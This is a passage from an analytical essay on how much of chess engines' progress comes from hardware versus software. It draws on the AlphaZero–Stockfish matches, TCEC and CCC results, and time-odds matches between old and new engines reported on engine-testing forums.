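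A hardware upgrade can therefore help one engine greatly and another not at all. In the forum thread *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?* (2020), a contributor called jp collected speeds for Leela of 30 to 40 positions a second on a processor and 31,723 on an RTX 2080, a fast graphics card of the time. The card makes Leela about 900 times faster and leaves Stockfish's speed unchanged, so no single number describes how much the hardware has improved.

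### The AlphaZero matches

DeepMind published two main matches against Stockfish 8. The second appeared in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018).

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 gigabyte of hash | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
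| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

I calculated the leads from the scores. The first lead has a margin of error of about 33 points and the second about 8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

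The conditions of the 2017 match probably made Stockfish weaker. Its hash table was only twice the size recommended for eight threads at 60+0.6, a time control that allows about two seconds a move. Stockfish ran 64 threads for a minute a move, which is about 240 times as much work. The fixed minute also kept it from spending more time on difficult positions. The 2018 match removed that restriction and ran Stockfish on hardware based on that of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines. AlphaZero still won clearly, and it also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

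The preprint plots the strength of AlphaZero and Stockfish against thinking time, from 40 milliseconds a move upwards. AlphaZero gained more from additional time, so even on the hardware DeepMind chose, the size of its lead depended on the time control.

In 2018 Silver and colleagues tested this more directly by reducing AlphaZero's time while Stockfish kept its full time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, searching about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched. In shogi, it scored 46% against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

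These time handicaps partly address the complaint about unequal hardware, because cutting AlphaZero's time to a tenth has about the same effect as making its hardware ten times slower. So AlphaZero was stronger in that match even if its four TPUs gave it a tenfold hardware advantage over Stockfish's 44 cores, though this does not follow if the advantage was 1,000-fold.

### What counts as equal hardware?

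Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. They noted that Stockfish could not use GPUs or TPUs, and that a first-generation TPU was about as fast as a Titan V, a GPU that anyone could buy. In *about the term of equal hardware* (2019), the forum contributor CMCanavessi defended the same rule at TCEC, arguing that nobody has an unfair advantage if every engine may use all the hardware and some developers choose not to.

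This is a reasonable rule for a competition, but it can't be used to work out how much of a win is due to the hardware, because the engines could have hardware of very different value. In the same thread, Uri Blass suggested measuring hardware by the time it takes to do a specific chess task with the best available software. But then a GPU's measured performance improves whenever someone writes a better program for it.

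Engine testers wanted something simpler. In 2018 Dietrich Kappe proposed the Leela ratio, which *Interessanter Blog-Artikel* reproduces from the Leela project's blog:

Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's positions per second / Stockfish 9's positions per second.

The number 875 is 70 million divided by 80,000, so a ratio of 1 means the same balance of speeds as in AlphaZero's first match. A ratio above 1 means the GPU has the advantage by this measure. In the post's example, a laptop ran Leela at 10,000 positions a second and Stockfish at 1.41 million on one core, for a ratio of 6.2.

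That laptop ran a smaller network, with 15 blocks of 192 channels. The 20-block network needs about 2.4 times as many multiplications, so switching to it would have cut the ratio to about 2.6 without any change in the hardware. The ratio also depends on the time control, as Kai Laskos pointed out in *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"* (corres, 2019). Kappe wrote there that he had meant the ratio to counter "ridiculous testing conditions", such as matches between Leela on a fast GPU and Stockfish on a single core. By then he considered it naive and outdated.

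In *A more interesting question about GPU verses CPU* (2018), Daniel Shawul compared the peak floating-point rates of Leela's two GTX 1080 Ti cards, about 22 trillion operations a second, and Stockfish's 44-core machine, about 1 trillion. By this measure Leela had 22 times as much computing power and still could not match Stockfish, so Shawul concluded that a handwritten evaluation was far more efficient. But Stockfish in 2018 mostly did integer operations, comparisons and memory lookups, so the machine's floating-point rate is a poor measure of how well it could run Stockfish.

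In the 2020 thread, jp worked out how many positions Stockfish should search for each one of Leela's under several other rules:

| Rule | Stockfish positions per Leela position |
|---|---|
| Same balance as in AlphaZero's 2017 match | 875 |
| Equal power consumption | 1,660 to 2,050 |
| An ordinary PC with a cheap graphics card | 3,400 |
| A budget PC with built-in graphics | 8,400 |
| Both engines on the same processor | 450,000 |

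The higher power figure includes the processor that a GPU still needs. jp estimated Leela's speed on the two ordinary PCs from general graphics benchmarks, so those rows are approximate. Even so, the fairest ratio by one rule is over 500 times the fairest ratio by another.

### How the rule changes the ranking

Matches that fix the number of positions each engine searches per move show which of these differences are large enough to change the winner. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, Leela searched 10 positions per move and played about as well as Stockfish 10 did with 4,875, a ratio of 487 to 1. When the ratio was 1,000 to 1, Leela scored only 16.5 points in 54 games.

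On Kappe's example laptop, Stockfish searched 141 positions for each one Leela searched. Leela would have been the stronger engine there if the break-even ratio of 487 applied, but Stockfish would have been stronger under every rule in jp's table. Stockfish could also be stronger on a real laptop. In *Leela has no chance on anything below RTX cards series* (2019), Ingo Weidner measured 2,000 to 3,000 positions a second for Leela on a mobile graphics card and 3.4 million for Stockfish 10 on two cores, a ratio of between 1,130 and 1,700 to 1.

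The break-even point depends on the computing budget. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 at 10,000 to 1, with enough time to search about a million positions per move instead of 10. If we apply that result to jp's table, AlphaZero is ahead under every rule except the last. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because Stockfish 10 was stronger than Stockfish 8, and Leela and AlphaZero used different networks. But the preprint's curves also suggest that the large network needs less of a hardware advantage in longer games.

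Another contributor to the 2020 thread proposed avoiding the problem by defining equal hardware as whatever hardware makes the match end 50–50. jp objected that this just finds the hardware on which the engines are equally strong. This definition would hide any difference between the programs, which is what the match should measure.

### Leela on an ordinary processor

Running both engines on the same CPU favours the one designed for CPUs, even though it looks like the most neutral rule. Testers must also choose which CPU to use. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that Leela would reach about 3,000 Elo under tournament conditions on a Pentium 200, a mid-1990s chip. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing power to reach the same level.

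A factor of two is surprisingly small, and it probably does not hold for Leela's larger networks. Suppose a Pentium 200 is 300 times slower than the processor in jp's comparison. If Leela searches 35 positions a second on that processor, it would search about 20 in three minutes on the Pentium. Going by the test at 10 positions, Stockfish would need about 10,000 positions to play equally well, which the Pentium could search in about a second. Leela would then need well over a hundred times as much computing power as Stockfish.

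Both estimates can be right if Hippke used a much smaller network. Hippke also simulated slower machines by limiting the number of positions searched and converting the results to processor speeds, while keeping memory constant. This method assumes that an old processor slows Leela down by the same factor as other programs, but an old chip without vector instructions would slow Leela down far more. Hippke found that neural engines scaled considerably worse to slow machines, especially without GPUs, and warned that some machines might be unable to run the network.

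Leela does better on modern processors than jp's ratio of 450,000 suggests. Lc0's *WCCC* records that in a 2022 championship where every engine ran on the same model of laptop processor, Leela came third with 6.5 points out of 10, half a point behind the leaders. In that year's main event, which set no limit on hardware, Leela ran on eight A100 data-centre GPUs, tied for first place and lost the play-off. Ten games are too few to rank engines reliably, but they show that Leela could compete without a GPU.

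### Newer networks and the latest championships

Since AlphaZero, Leela's developers have switched its networks from convolution to transformers. In the early convolutional networks, each square combines information from its neighbours at every layer, so information needs several layers to cross the board. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that these networks had trouble with pieces that act on each other from a distance, such as two rooks lined up behind a queen. In a transformer, any square can use information from any other in a single layer. The new design added more than 100 Elo.

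Larger networks raise the same problem as wider ones do in Stockfish. The BT4 network was twice the size of its predecessor, according to the project's account quoted in Srdja's *Lc0 Blog Post*. Its successor, BT5, runs at about half BT4's speed. In December 2025 a contributor to the thread *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (2025) passed on a warning that BT5 was weaker than BT4, was not recommended for personal use, and would need several of the newest graphics cards to compete. Whether BT5 improves on BT4 therefore depends on how many graphics cards the user has.

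Programmers have also made Leela run better on a wider range of accelerators. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026) reports new code for Apple and AMD hardware and improvements for Nvidia's. Like the MMX patch for NNUE, this kind of work changes the measured speed of existing chips.

TCEC's long series of 100-game finals between Leela and Stockfish shows how much extra hardware has helped. The scores come from Lc0's tournament record and from a list that Blass posted in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026).

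| Season | Leela's accelerators | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (2020) | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 52.5 |
| 19 (2020) | 4 V100 | 45.5 |
| 23 (2022) | 2 A100 | 41.5 |
| 24 (2023) | 2 A100 | 48 |
| 25 (2023) | 2 A100 | 48 |
| 26 (2024) | 2 A100 | 43 |
| 27 (2024–25) | 2 A100 | 41.5 |
| 28 (2025) | 8 RTX 5090 | 42.5 |

Stockfish last lost a final in Season 17. It adopted NNUE a few months later, shortly before Season 19. Leela recovered in 2023, when it first used transformers, while still running on the same GPUs. It then fell behind again. Each of these changes is uncertain because the margin of error is about six points either way.

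For Season 28, TCEC replaced the two A100s with eight RTX 5090s. According to Chessdom, which organises the championship, this raised the number of general-purpose GPU cores from 13,824 to about 174,080. Leela's score barely changed, but the organisers had also given the other engines a much faster machine, with 256 processor cores, and Stockfish had improved. Without matches between the old and new versions on each machine, nobody can say how much these changes offset one another.

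In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), a discussion among engine programmers and testers, Ed Schröder asked whether it could be fair to give Stockfish 512 processor threads and Leela eight GPUs. Vincent Lejeune replied that Leela had 174,080 cores, so the comparison was unfair to Stockfish. Counting cores is useless here because a GPU core does far less on its own than a processor core.

Jonathan Rosenthal compared power and price instead. Leela's eight GPUs are rated at 4,600 watts in total and Stockfish's two processors at 720, a factor of 6.4. Chessdom lists the GPUs at 3,600 watts, which lowers the factor to 5. The GPUs cost about $2,500 each, or $20,000 in total, while refurbished processors cost about $5,000. Leela's GPUs therefore cost two to four times as much as Stockfish's processors, depending on whether the $5,000 is for one processor or both. Leela also has two processors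 of its own. Leela had the hardware advantage by either measure, but Stockfish still won by 57.5 to 42.5.

The Computer Chess Championship (CCC), run by Chess.com, balances its hardware differently. Its engines use either two A100 GPUs or two 64-core processors, and each pair draws roughly 500 watts. Leela has done worse there than in TCEC. In January 2026 it was sixth of the six engines in the semifinals, with 23 points from 52 games, according to Uski's *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*. It later finished fifth in the rapid event. But in TCEC's Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, it came third, as Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports, and scored 50% in its few games against Stockfish.

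In *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, Uski estimated that Leela ran about ten times as fast at TCEC as at CCC, and that doubling the processor cores from 128 to 256 adds only 1 or 2 Elo to the other engines. That would explain much of the difference in Leela's placing between the two events. They also use different time controls, so hardware may not be the only cause.

Andrew Grant, an engine programmer, argued that CCC's results are a good measure of software progress because its hardware has stayed the same for years. Leela has fallen from first place to fifth on that hardware. The comparison holds hardware constant, but only at one ratio of processor power to GPU power. With ten times as many GPUs, the same versions of the programs might finish in a different order.

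The choice of openings can also hide the difference in strength between engines. TCEC's finals use unbalanced openings to produce decisive games. In September 2025 Leela and Stockfish played 100 fast games without them. *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (2025) records 99 draws and one win for Leela, which came when Stockfish ran out of time.

### Computing spent before the game

These comparisons count only the computing an engine does while it plays. AlphaZero had used far more before its first game against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours to play 44 million training games, and a smaller number of newer TPUs to adjust the network. The training games alone took 45,000 TPU-hours. The match machine, with its four TPUs, would have needed about 15 months to play them.

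We can also estimate how many positions AlphaZero searched in training. It spent about 40 milliseconds and 800 simulations on each move. At that rate, 5,000 TPUs could play about 4 billion moves in nine hours, or some 3.2 trillion simulations. The desktop processor in jp's comparison, at 35 positions a second, would take about 3,000 years. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, managed about a trillion arithmetic operations a second and would have needed roughly 300 years if it could have run at full speed throughout.

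All this work produced a file of about 24 million weights. At two bytes each, they take up 47 megabytes, which a well-equipped 1997 PC could have held in memory. The PC could have used the network to play chess, evaluating only one position every few seconds, but no one in 1997 could have trained the network.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours but passed Stockfish after four. ASCI Red would still have needed more than a century to do the computing from those four hours.

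Stockfish also relies on a great deal of computing done before the game. It never uses a GPU during play, but its developers train its networks on data that the Leela project's volunteers produced largely on GPUs. This helped make the current networks as strong as they are, though Thorsten Czub went too far in *The future of computer chess* (2025) when he called Stockfish's neural evaluation a side effect of Leela's use of GPUs. NNUE came from shogi, and programmers had tried neural networks in chess since the 1990s.

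Testing also takes a lot of computing. Tuning Muzhen Gaming's search settings, for example, took 152,000 games. If each side makes 60 moves and uses all its time, a game at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move lasts nearly ten minutes, so the tuning took the equivalent of close to three years on one processor core. A core a hundred times slower, such as one from the mid-1990s, would have needed about 300 years to search as many positions. This tuning produced one small gain, and Stockfish's developers have adopted thousands of changes.

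In the 2025 thread, John Kominek described the volunteers' machines behind Stockfish as effectively a supercomputer cluster, whose results the developers then bring to desktops, laptops and phones. He wrote that the Stockfish we know would not exist if the developers had had only phones to work with.

The four-rating table does not show any of this. When a tester runs a modern engine on an old computer, the whole gain over the old engine counts as a software gain, even though part of it comes from computation done on modern hardware before the test.

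### The case for calling it software

One can reply that a program is software no matter how it was made. Once the weights exist, they are easy to copy, and the old computer needs no new parts to use them. Programmers also put years of work into earlier engines, and nobody subtracts that work when measuring how much the engines improved. Kominek partly agreed, writing that moving modern programs to older machines reveals dramatic improvements in software "regardless of how they came to be". But he also thought that hardware and software had each enabled advances in the other, and that no one could fully separate their effects.

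This reply seems right for anyone deciding what to install on an old computer, because a program's history doesn't affect how well it plays. The answer changes if we want to know how far research could have advanced without bigger computers, because the training and testing would also have had to run on the old machines. AlphaZero's network would count as software progress for the first question, even though it could not have been trained under the conditions of the second.

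One of Christiano's controls was to remove heuristics that the old team lacked the computing to learn, but removing a neural engine's weights would leave almost nothing to test. A better experiment would be to train a new network with modern methods but only as much computing as a 1990s team could have afforded, then run it on a 1990s machine. Its lead over the engines of that time would measure the gain that better ideas alone could have produced, and the gap between it and a fully trained network of the same size would measure the gain from the extra training.

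## Matches between old and new engines on old and new machines

No one seems to have trained such a network. Testers have instead played existing engines from different eras against each other, usually on unequal hardware or with unequal time. In the four-rating table, A and B are the old program's ratings on the old and new machines, and C and D are the new program's. Each test measures one or two of the differences between these ratings, and none measures all four ratings under the same conditions.

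### Crafty in 1995 and 2010

Hyatt compared Crafty 10.18, from 1995, with version 23.4, from 2010. In *Final results* (2010), he reported playing two runs of 30,000 games with each version, on the same modern hardware and against the same opponents. The old version scored 22% and the new one 66%, a difference of 360 Elo. This difference is D − B, the software gain on the new machine.

Hyatt estimated the hardware gain less directly. Crafty 10.18 searched about 20,000 nodes a second on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1995 and 30 million on a six-core i7 in 2010. He counted each core after the first as 0.7 of a core, so the six were worth 4.5. At 5 million nodes a second per core, that gives 22.5 million, a little over 1,000 times the 1995 speed. He rounded this down to 1,024, or ten doublings.

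Hyatt measured the effect of doubling hardware speed by giving Crafty 10.18 half its normal time, and then a quarter, while its opponents kept all of theirs. The first halving lowered its rating by 76 Elo and the second by another 88. At about 80 Elo per doubling, he estimated B − A as 800 Elo for ten doublings, eight of which he extrapolated. He concluded that about two-thirds of the progress since 1995 had come from hardware and one-third from software.

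The 800-point estimate could be too low or too high. It would be too low if, as Hyatt expected, each further halving lowers the rating by more. But at three minutes a move, the 1995 Pentium searched 3.6 million nodes, which one core of the i7 searches in less than a second. If the engines in the test games could already search about that many nodes per move, the ten doublings all lie above the range he measured, and each probably adds less than 76 points. Hyatt also counted hardware first and software last, which favours hardware when returns diminish, but the size of this effect can't be calculated without the missing rating, C.

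A contributor, rbarreira, objected that the question was about chess programs in general, not Crafty. Crafty had been competitive in the mid-1990s, when two versions of it finished third and fourth in a world microcomputer championship, but by 2010 it was 200 to 300 Elo behind Rybka. Adding that gap raises the software gain to between 560 and 660 Elo. Hyatt answered that hardware would still be ahead, and with a hardware gain of 800 Elo it is, at 55 to 59% of the total. But he had also seen recent estimates of 50 to 70 Elo per doubling. At 60 Elo per doubling, hardware adds 600 Elo and its share falls to between 48 and 52%. Which contributed more therefore depends on the hardware gain, which Hyatt mostly extrapolated.

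### New programs on slower machines

A more direct test gives the new program the slow machine and the old program the fast one. It compares C with B, and the result has a convenient property. C − B is the gain from the new program alone minus the gain from the new machine alone:

C − B = (C − A) − (B − A).

C − B is also the gain from the new program when it comes last minus the gain from the new machine when it comes last, (D − B) − (D − C). The interaction adds the same amount to both gains, so it cancels out. The difference between the two Shapley shares is also C − B. One match can therefore show which of the two upgrades is worth more, even when nobody can say how much of the total gain to attribute to each.

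Uri Blass cited two such matches in the *Hardware vs Software* thread, both from the Swedish association that publishes a long-running rating list. Rybka 3 ran on a single 1.2 GHz core, while its opponents ran on a 2.4 GHz quad-core with eight times as much computing power by clock speed and core count alone. Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II.

However, the opponents were not old programs. Blass argued that both were clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor program in 2005, so three years of software progress must have been worth more than a factor of ten. Hyatt called such comparisons amateurish, because there were better and worse programs in every period. A match between different teams' programs measures differences between the teams as well as between the dates. With 79 games in all, the margin of error is also about 60 Elo either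 way.

In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014), a writer for the chess software company ChessBase (not the Silver of the AlphaZero papers), tested a wider hardware gap. He had heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers were faster. So he ran Komodo 8 on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a quad-core i7. When he timed Komodo on both machines, it took about 50 times as long on the phone to search 20 plies from the starting position.

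Komodo won four games and drew two. Silver had to enter every move by hand, so he stopped at six games, playing each of three openings twice with colours reversed. The score corresponds to a lead of 280 Elo, but six games are too few to make that estimate reliable. If the two sides had been equal, Komodo would have won all four decisive games about one time in 16.

Readers disputed the factor of 50. One said that a desktop is only 8 to 10 times as fast as a phone on most benchmarks. Another had timed chess engines on similar devices and got 41, which is the relevant figure here. It is harder to dismiss the objection that Shredder, the old program, might not use the new chip efficiently, because Silver measured the ratio with Komodo. But according to speeds that Hippke later collected, a good PC became roughly ten times faster in eight years, so even if the true factor was well below 50, Shredder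 had a larger advantage than eight years of hardware progress would have given it.

### Should the old program be rewritten?

In the forum thread *harware vs software advances*, Kai Laskos reported a 3,200-game match in which Houdini 1.5 and Deep Shredder 9 each had 0.05 seconds a move and one megabyte of hash. Houdini scored 95.9%, a lead of 546 Elo (±25). Laskos considered these limits equivalent to using hardware 12 to 14 years old at a normal time control. The match therefore gives an estimate of C − A, the software gain on the old machine, which Hyatt's tests had left out.

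Shredder 9 was about 20 Elo stronger than Shredder 7.04, the best engine of 2002, so Laskos estimated that software progress added 566 Elo over nine years, or about 60 a year. He estimated that hardware added 300 to 350 Elo over the same period, or about 35 a year.

Matthew Hull objected that nobody had optimised that version of Shredder for modern chips. If a rewrite would have made it 50 or 100% faster, part of Houdini's lead came from hardware that Shredder could not use. Laskos replied that even a 50% speedup was improbable and would change the result by only 40 Elo, and that doubling the speed would change it by about 70. He said that the relative speeds of Fritz, Crafty, Shredder and Hiarcs had hardly changed in ten years, whatever the machine.

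rbarreira thought 50% quite possible. A newer compiler produced much faster code for 64-bit boards, the popcnt instruction could add another 10%, and the move from 32 to 64 bits came on top of that. Laskos then allowed 80%, worth about 70 Elo at such a fast time control, and lowered his estimate for software from 60 Elo a year to 55. Hardware stayed at 35.

Hull proposed rewriting an old open-source program, whose speed in its own time is on record, for a modern chip and measuring how much faster it runs. That ratio would be the true hardware factor, and testers could apply it to any program by adjusting the time or adding delay loops. Nobody in the discussion did this. Hyatt had raised a similar objection when Dailey ran an old copy of Rebel on a 2010 machine, because the test left out the gains from 64-bit words, extra registers and extra cores.

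A new engine on an old machine needs a correction too. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke guessed that Stockfish 8, run unchanged on an old PC, might lose a factor of a few in speed. At 70 to 85 Elo per doubling, a factor of three would be worth 110 to 135 Elo. For engines of this period, rewriting either program would therefore change the lead by perhaps a hundred points, compared with the more than five hundred that Laskos had measured. With neural evaluation the correction could be much larger, as the MMX patch for the Pentium III showed.

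### How much a doubling adds

Hyatt, Laskos and most of the others relied on a rule of thumb for the value of a doubling. Hippke measured it for Stockfish 8 over a range of about 4,000 to 1. He started from a known rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million nodes per move, played Stockfish against itself with half the time, then halved the time again, for twelve halvings in all. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 Elo and the last by 335.

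The individual steps jump about (one halving cost 108 and the next only 67), even though Hippke raised the number of games from 100 to 1,000 in the second half of the experiment. Taking the halvings in pairs smooths this out:

| Nodes per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 4,369,000 | 3,268 | 17 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 32 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 88 |
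| 68,000 | 2,802 | 114 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 182 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 268 |

The Elo gained per doubling varies widely across this table. The familiar figure of 70 is about right for a few hundred thousand nodes per move, but it is four times the actual gain at the highest node counts and a quarter of it at the lowest. The strongest engines now gain even less. In fast games in March 2026, Stockfish 18 gained 12 Elo from a second core and another 10 from doubling to four cores, and about nine in ten games were drawn.

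In an earlier experiment that Hippke added to his graph, the gain for Houdini 3 (2013) fell below 70 Elo per doubling only above 4 million nodes per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. Taken alone, this difference is what a clean fourfold software gain would produce, because it would shift the whole curve to the left. But a commenter who compared the two plots found that they looked quite different, and asked whether Stockfish was simply better optimised for small amounts of hardware.

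Hippke doubted that anyone optimises engines for searches of very few nodes. Developers tune them for championships, where engines search many millions of nodes per move, and test changes in fast games, where engines search a few million. In the thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, bnemias described running Stockfish 7 on a machine about as fast as a 90 MHz Pentium. Another contributor took a different view from Hippke's, arguing that an engine tuned in very fast games on a modern computer is already tuned for normal games on a slow one. The arithmetic supports this for a PC of the mid-1990s, but not for the slower machines of the 1980s. At 30,000 nodes a second, the PC searches 5.4 million nodes in three minutes, which is within the range that developers test.

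### From nodes to years

Hippke used these curves to estimate how many years new software was ahead of old software. The first estimate, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, rated computers by MIPS (millions of instructions per second). On that basis, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, on a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. A year later, Hippke used measured Stockfish speeds instead, which moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached that level around 2006, so the revised lead was about ten years. Hippke described the earlier estimate as more like 15 years.

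MIPS overstate how well an old processor runs Stockfish. In one list of benchmarks, a Ryzen 1800 runs at 304,510 MIPS and searches 14.4 million nodes a second, or 47 nodes per million instructions. A 150 MHz Pentium runs at 282 MIPS and searches 5,626 nodes a second, or 20 per million instructions. Estimating the Pentium's speed from the Ryzen's by MIPS therefore gives more than twice the real figure, which dates the necessary computer too early. If speeds double every 18 months, the error is about two years, most of the change from 1994 to 1997.

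The dates also depend on how much time the engine has per move. On Hippke's curve, a rating of 2,850 takes about 83,000 nodes per move. Hippke put a PC at about 200,000 nodes a second in 2000 and 100 million in 2021, and extending that growth back to 1997 gives about 80,000. Dating that level to 1997 therefore seems to assume only one second per move. With a three-minute limit per move, 460 nodes a second would be enough, and Hippke lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000 nodes a second. The lead would then be about 17 years instead of ten, provided the 386 had enough memory.

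### Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13

Paul Christiano's two-match design also needed an old engine on modern hardware. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, did this over a shorter period, with Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He used a good processor from each year. The 2013 processor searched 10 million nodes a second on all its cores, and the 2021 processor searched 78 million, about 8 times as many.

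Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 13 (uncertainty range 30 to 35), and this multiple is the compute-equivalent gain. With 8 times as much thinking time, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo.

Hippke then divided 189 by the rating gap between the two versions. The gap is 379 on the CCRL list, which rates many different engines, and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. The results are 50% and 30%, and Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30 to 50% of the progress. But the rating gap compares both programs on the same machine. It contains the software gain only, so 189 divided by it shows how large the hardware gain is relative to the software gain. To get hardware's share of the whole, one has to add them first:

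| Measure | Hardware | Software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, with the CCRL gap | 189 | 379 | 33% |
| Elo, with the Stockfish team's gap | 189 | 631 | 23% |
| Doublings of computation | 3 | 5 | 38% |

Factors of 8 and 32 are three and five doublings, respectively. The doublings are probably the best of the three measures, because they come from one set of matches and do not mix Hippke's Elo figure with someone else's.

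All three are based on games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke assumed that the result would hold in longer games but did not test this. The 2021 chip's advantage comes partly from having more cores, and multiplying the thinking time on one core strengthens play more than multiplying the number of cores by the same factor.

The two figures for the software gap differ by 252 Elo, apparently mostly because of how the games were set up. Elo ratings assume that a player's lead over one opponent carries over to others. But two versions of Stockfish evaluate positions in similar ways, so the newer one probably finds nearly everything the older one finds and a little more, and wins more consistently than it would against an unrelated engine as strong as the older version. The openings can also widen the gap. Hippke concluded that self-testing inflates ratings. Stockfish's figure of up to 44 Elo for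 version 19 also comes from matches against its predecessor.

The same caution applies to the Stockfish 8 curve, since every step in it is a match between Stockfish and a slower copy of itself. The curve drops 1,399 points, from 3,302 to 1,903. If self-play inflated this drop by as much as it inflated the gap between versions 3 and 13, the real drop would be about 840. The curve would still bend, but Stockfish 8 would be much stronger at the bottom. Hyatt's halvings do not have this problem because he measured them against other programs.

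### When the old engine loses every game

Hippke chose versions 3 and 13 because an older engine had proved too weak to measure. He first tried Fritz from 1997, but it could not communicate with modern testing software. He then took Rebel 6, which Ed Schröder had converted, and ran it against Stockfish overnight with equal time on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

A clean sweep sets only a lower limit on the difference. With no draws in 1,000 games, the true rate of draws is probably below 0.3%, which by the Elo formula puts Stockfish at least 1,130 points ahead. That is odd, because the rated difference between Stockfish 13 and Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium is also 1,129, and Rebel should have been hundreds of points closer on a modern computer. If it had been 600 rating points behind, it would have scored about 30 points in the 1,000 games. Rebel ran through an adapter that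 used up some of its time, which may have hurt it, and the Elo formula may not hold for players so far apart. Either way, subtracting one of these ratings from the other would not isolate the hardware gain.

Laskos had the same difficulty in *Some fun with Komodo 8*, which tested the 2014 engine against Shredder 6, which he dated to 2002. Both engines had one minute per game plus 0.15 seconds per move, and Komodo won 99 games and drew one. Laskos estimated its lead at about 920 Elo, but a second draw would have lowered the estimate to about 800.

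Laskos got a more useful result by limiting both engines to a depth of ten plies, which made them roughly equal (Komodo scored 48 out of 100). Shredder needed 2.33 million nodes per move to reach that depth and Komodo 64,000, a ratio of 36. Laskos rounded this up to 40 and doubled it because he thought Shredder took twice as long per node, so he estimated that Shredder needed about 80 times as much time as Komodo. But in his timed match Komodo searched only 20% more nodes per second than Shredder, which would make the factor about 44.

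Another solution is to add players of intermediate strength. Dailey used such "bridge" players in his tests so that every program met opponents close to its own strength. Miguel Ballicora compared this to finding the height of a building by measuring each floor and adding up the results. Hippke's halvings work in the same way. The intermediate players should preferably be different programs, though, because self-play will exaggerate the measured difference in strength at each step.

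### Time odds of a thousand to one

Most testers since 2020 have handicapped the new engine until the match is close. In the thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Drost, 2020), Roman Zhukov reported a match between Fruit 2.1, from 2005, and a Stockfish version from April 2020, just before Stockfish adopted NNUE. Both used one core of the same processor. Fruit had 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds a move. The match took about five days.

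Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, for a lead of 151 Elo. Fruit searched an average of 275 million nodes per move and Stockfish 187,000. Fruit also searched two plies deeper, so Stockfish's advantage did not come from depth alone. Zhukov intended the small budget to match a machine that searches about 1,000 nodes a second and has three minutes for each move. In 1975, Slate and Atkin's Chess 4 searched about 700 nodes a second on a CDC 6600 supercomputer.

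So 15 years of software progress, without neural networks, was worth more than a 1,000-fold increase in time. In a 2025 discussion of the match in *The future of computer chess*, a contributor called syzygy estimated that a single processor core had become less than ten times faster over those years.

That factor is far larger than the 32 between Stockfish 3 and 13, and the different programs and longer period account for only part of the difference. The compute-equivalent gain also grows with the budget. In late 2025, Blass's *new stockfish with 10n nodes per move against stockfish1.9.1* proposed a series of matches in which the old engine's node count would increase by the square of the new engine's factor. If the new engine went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, the old one would go from 10 million to 40 million. John Kominek, who had data on both engines, projected that the first match would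 be even and that the new engine, Stockfish 17.1, would do increasingly well after that.

Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, gave two more points of equality. Version 1.9.1 is from 2011.

| Nodes per move, Stockfish 17.1 | Nodes per move for equal strength, Stockfish 1.9.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| about 8,000 | 4 million | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
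| just under 33,000 | 256 million | 8,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the new engine's budget rises fourfold and the old engine's 64-fold, so the ratio of old to new rises sixteenfold. If the algorithmic gain were independent of hardware, the ratio would be the same in every row. The figures are approximate because they come from curves fitted through many matches, and they count nodes instead of time. A node takes longer in a neural engine, so measuring time would lower all three ratios, but it would not explain the sixteenfold increase.

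Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reprints a test by a player called EvilNalu, who wanted to know how slow a computer must be before Stockfish 17.1 plays no better than the best humans. He ran it at about 1,600 nodes a second on a Raspberry Pi Zero, which has the processor of an old, cheap phone. Even at that speed, Stockfish was far too strong for Fritz Bahrain, which had drawn a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Fritz could not play games with unequal time limits, so EvilNalu replaced it with Stockfish 1.0, which was about 50 Elo stronger than Fritz.

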